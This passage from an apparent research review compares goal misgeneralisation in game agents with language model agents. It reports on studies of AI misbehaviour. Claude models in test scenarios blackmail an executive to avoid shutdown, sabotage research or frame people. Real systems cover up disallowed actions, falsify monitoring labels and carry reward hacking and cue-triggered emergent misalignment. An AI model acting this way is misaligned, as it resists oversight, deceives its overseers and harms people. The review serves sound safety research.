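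Some agents fit this pattern. The maze agent trained with cheese anywhere in a 5 by 5 region responded to cheese more strongly near the corner. Some gridworld agents also learned to reach the cheese in many positions but not all. Ngo and colleagues describe a similar risk for systems that understand how people supervise them: when supervisors penalize the misbehaviour they notice, it is hard to tell whether the system has improved or has learned which misbehaviour goes unnoticed. The CoinRun agents don't understand their supervision, but testing them only with moved coins would likewise miss any proxy that those coins don't expose.

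However, Shah and colleagues' agents, which trained with coins only near the end of each level, still collected them wherever they appeared.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a related experiment in the gridworld. In the distinguishing levels, the cheese was always in a square region around the top left corner, but in the tests it could be anywhere. Agents trained on levels chosen by regret sometimes learned to find the cheese throughout the maze. Agents trained in the ordinary way did badly whatever the size of the region, so their failures don't show that a small region teaches a narrower proxy.

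Of the four readings, the narrower proxy matters most for predicting behaviour under combined shifts, and it is the least tested. There is good evidence that the data left the goal open when training included no counterexamples. The small thresholds alone provide little support for a shallow proxy.

### An experiment to separate the readings

An experiment on all four could use a gridworld in which the cheese always lies on a dish. Both would usually be in the top left corner, but in the distinguishing levels they would be somewhere else, still together. Each object would have one input layer.

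One group of agents would train from the start on a mix of 10% distinguishing levels and 90% ordinary ones. A second group would train on ordinary levels until it reliably went to the empty corner in tests, then train on the mix for the same number of steps as the first group. Copies of both groups would then train on only ordinary levels for another full run. At several points, the experimenter would test every agent in all eight combinations of cheese in or away from the corner, cheese on or off the dish, and inner walls present or absent. The experimenter would record whether the mouse went to the cheese, the dish, the corner or none of them in each test.

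| Reading | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The proxy was shallow | The second group learns to leave the corner about as fast as the first |
| The data left the goal open | When the cheese and dish are apart, some seeds produce cheese-seekers and others dish-seekers |
| Correction works only while training continues | Agents drift back to the corner during the final run on ordinary levels |
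| A narrower proxy replaced the first | Agents find the cheese on the dish in any position, but go to the dish when the two are apart |

The second and fourth results could easily occur together. The experimenter could test whether the narrower proxy depends on an even choice by adding a second layer for the cheese. If the goal was open, this should turn most dish-seekers into cheese-seekers.

The experiment would take around 100 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 1,200 for the main experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. This estimate assumes 30 seeds per group and, for each pair of agents, as much training as about five ordinary runs in this kind of gridworld, which take about 40 minutes each.

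If the second group corrected slowly, it would still be unclear whether the agents were strongly disposed to seek the corner or just came across the cheese too rarely to learn from it. Starting the mouse next to the cheese in some of the distinguishing levels would help tell these causes apart, since even a corner-seeking agent would then sometimes step on the cheese by accident and receive the reward.

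## Evidence from language model agents

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. It becomes an agent when a program carries out what it writes, for instance by sending an email or moving a character through a maze. The CoinRun agent started from random weights and learned only from the reward in one game, whereas a language model first learns from an enormous collection of text that includes stories, computer code and discussions of video games. This stage is called pretraining. Developers then train the model further through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it receives reward for its own answers and actions. The user of the finished model states a goal in the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts.

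Proxies are harder to identify in language models. Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level during training, but nobody can list everything that accompanied good answers throughout a language model's training. The intended goal is also less definite, because training rewards the model for doing what the prompt asks, within limits set by the developer, and prompts differ.

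Experimenters can avoid part of this problem by planting a proxy themselves. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained language models on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models learned to choose by position, and this carried over to data outside their training. Further training without the bias reversed the change, though unevenly. The setup closely resembles CoinRun because the correct answer and its position always coincided. It also tested whether an established proxy could be corrected, which the CoinRun experiments did not measure. But choosing an option is a single decision, so the experiment can't show whether a proxy guides a long series of actions in changing surroundings.

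### A prompted agent in changed grids

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* covers longer tasks. The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, in MiniGrid mazes without training it on the task. The model received the whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square named in the prompt, reasoning in writing before each move.

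The agent ran ten times in each of 300 generated grids, ten for every combination of five sizes and six wall densities. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97% in 7 by 7 grids to 79% in 15 by 15 grids. It was 100% in grids without inner walls and 67% in those with the densest walls.

The agent may have made these errors because it was heading for a different square or because it represented the maze inaccurately. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers trained small classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. Many of the errors therefore look like capability failures caused by an inaccurate representation of the maze. Some of these moves must have been right in the reconstructed grid by chance, since a move that is wrong for the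 real goal square is sometimes right for a goal two squares away.

The researchers also changed the grids in four ways that left the difficulty the same. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped the start and the goal, or transposed the grid, exchanging its rows and columns. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. Transposing a grid is equivalent to rotating and then reflecting it, so the tests included a simple combined shift.

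However, an average over many grids can hide a directional habit. If the original grids already had goals in all directions, an agent that was better at going right would do worse in some mirrored grids and better in others, and the two effects would roughly cancel. Comparing moves to the right with moves to the left would be a more sensitive test.

"Go to the goal square" therefore describes this agent fairly well across changes in size, density and orientation. But the prompt gave the agent that goal, so these tests measure how reliably a model follows an instruction. They are not evidence that a learned proxy stays the same across shifts, because they don't test which goal an agent learned in training, as the CoinRun tests do.

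### A key without a door

Another part of the study comes closer to testing for a proxy. In one type of grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent fetched the key it needed in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the key served no purpose, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were off the shortest route, but three-quarters of those went towards the key.

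In a third type of grid, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. An agent with no preference between the routes would be unlikely to do so that often in about 100 runs. It could still have favoured that side for some other reason, so the 67% should be compared with how often it took the same route with the key removed. The agent reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key and 76% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

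This behaviour resembles that of the keys-and-chests agent, which collected keys it did not need, but the causes differ. That agent had learned the value of keys from reward in the same game. The researchers conjecture that GPT-OSS-20B learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. If so, the key is a proxy only in a loose sense, because nobody has shown that approaching keys ever correlated with reward in the model's training.

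The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained what the symbols for the key and the door meant. A model could reasonably take this as a hint that the key mattered. Replacing the key with a stone, while keeping the symbol and the rest of the prompt the same, would help separate the two explanations. If the agent went for the stone as often as it had gone for the key, the association with keys would not be the cause.

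Even if the conjecture is right, "it goes to the goal, with a slight pull towards keys" describes this agent better than "it seeks keys", because it left the key alone in 83% of the runs without a door. The pull had little effect on its success, and in the grids with two routes, the one with the key was no worse than the other.

### Training on cases like the test

Developers of language models face the practical question of whether varied training removes unwanted behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to correct such behaviour in Claude, the AI company Anthropic's family of models. In fictional test scenarios, a Claude model acted as an autonomous agent with a strong goal that it could advance by unethical means. In one scenario, it learned from company emails that it would be shut down and that the person responsible was having an affair,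 which it could use for blackmail. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

These scenarios are somewhat like distinguishing levels, because pursuing the assigned goal and behaving well require different actions. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well. This only reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across the three kinds of test from 22% to 15%.

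The researchers then produced new transcripts with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules. They deleted these instructions before training. The resulting answers more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring the temptation. With the best version of the instructions, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 15% to about 3%. The type of scenario stayed the same, so this improvement came from better answers, not more varied situations. With nearly three times as much data, the rate fell to about 1%.

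Training Claude on scenarios that resembled the test did not reduce its misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations. Claude's success on cases like those in training therefore poorly predicted its behaviour in other situations. The studies of repaired game agents did not include this kind of broader test.

Misbehaviour has also occurred outside tests. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions cyber exploits by Claude and other AI systems against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which contextual factors drove its decisions.

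### Training on something quite different

Training worked better with a dataset much less like the test, in which users faced the ethical dilemmas and the model only gave them advice. About 3 million tokens of this data (a token is a short piece of text, often a word) improved test scores as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misbehaviour in the audit.

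The researchers also improved the answers in the advice data by having Claude rewrite each one, as a last step, to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour in the tests was 19%, almost as high as before training, so the variety of situations in the data was not enough on its own to reduce misbehaviour much.

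The constitution was also useful as training material. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on generated documents about it and on stories in which AI systems behave admirably. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. A CoinRun agent can't be trained this way because it can learn about coins only by playing. Language models can apply a description of good conduct to situations the description never mentions, so we can infer little about how much varied data they need from how much a game agent needs.

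Reinforcement learning in varied environments allows a closer comparison with the game experiments. Kutasov and colleagues started with chat environments, most of which contained a harmful request. They left the requests unchanged but gave some environments more varied system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and descriptions of tools that the model could call but never needed. Mixing in these environments made test scores improve faster, by a small but significant amount. As with moved coins, features that had been nearly constant in training now varied, and the agent did better when they changed in the test. The comparison is limited because moving the coins separated the goal from a known proxy, and nobody knows what the tool descriptions did in this respect.

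Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail without appealing to a proxy. Most of Claude's earlier safety training was chat without tools, and they think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters in dramatic stories. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a research-sabotage scenario when the AI was given a name other than "Claude". The name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, so this looks more like behaviour that depends on context than pursuit of a single goal. It also fits one of the four readings of the game results, that the original training did not settle what the agent should do in the new situation.

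Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on those scenarios. Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only supporting evidence for the controlled experiments. In summer 2026, Anthropic published four further case studies, in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers.

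### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied how a fix for emergent misalignment can appear complete because the test leaves out the relevant context. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated topics. One common remedy is to mix the bad examples with harmless ones.

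In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were ordinary recipes without fish. When asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, the model never gave a harmful or otherwise misaligned answer. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the models eight general questions. They asked each question with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles a coding task. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

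| Model and share of insecure code in training | With the coding-style instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | 43.3% |

Without the instruction, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mix with up to 90% insecure code, so a standard test would have missed nearly all of the misalignment. With the instruction, reducing the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% made little difference to GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers.

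This result is consistent with the finding that a few varied levels can remove a proxy, because the harmless data included no counterexamples. Every fish recipe in the training set was poisonous, so a model that was harmful about fish and harmless otherwise fitted the data perfectly. Moving the coin in CoinRun reduced the reward for always running right, but the harmless recipes did not penalise the model for poisoning fish. A closer equivalent to the moved coins would be some safe fish recipes, or secure code in reply to the same requests that received insecure code. The harmful examples also taught the bad behaviour directly, which ordinary CoinRun levels do not.

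The lesson about testing also applies to the game agents. An agent that looks repaired in one set of environments may still have the old behaviour in another, as the narrower-proxy reading of the game results suggests. The mechanism could well be different, because the cue brought back a broad range of misbehaviour on topics unrelated to the training data, not just one small habit.

Dubiński and colleagues also tried training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, which worked much better. With the coding-style instruction, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time (roughly ten in 2,400), still about ten times the rate without the instruction. The result suggests that later training can remove most of an established behaviour, even when its cue is present.

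A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, in the hope that the model won't show it without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues used it on data that leads GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when a question has a certain format, adding an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. In nine of ten training runs, the models then almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt. They did so nearly every time with the training instruction, and at a substantial rate when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time, although only the seed of their training differed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had found the same kind of hidden difference between maze agents.

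All these experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning. For evidence from reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models had learned to exploit flaws in their reward. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the resulting misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents.
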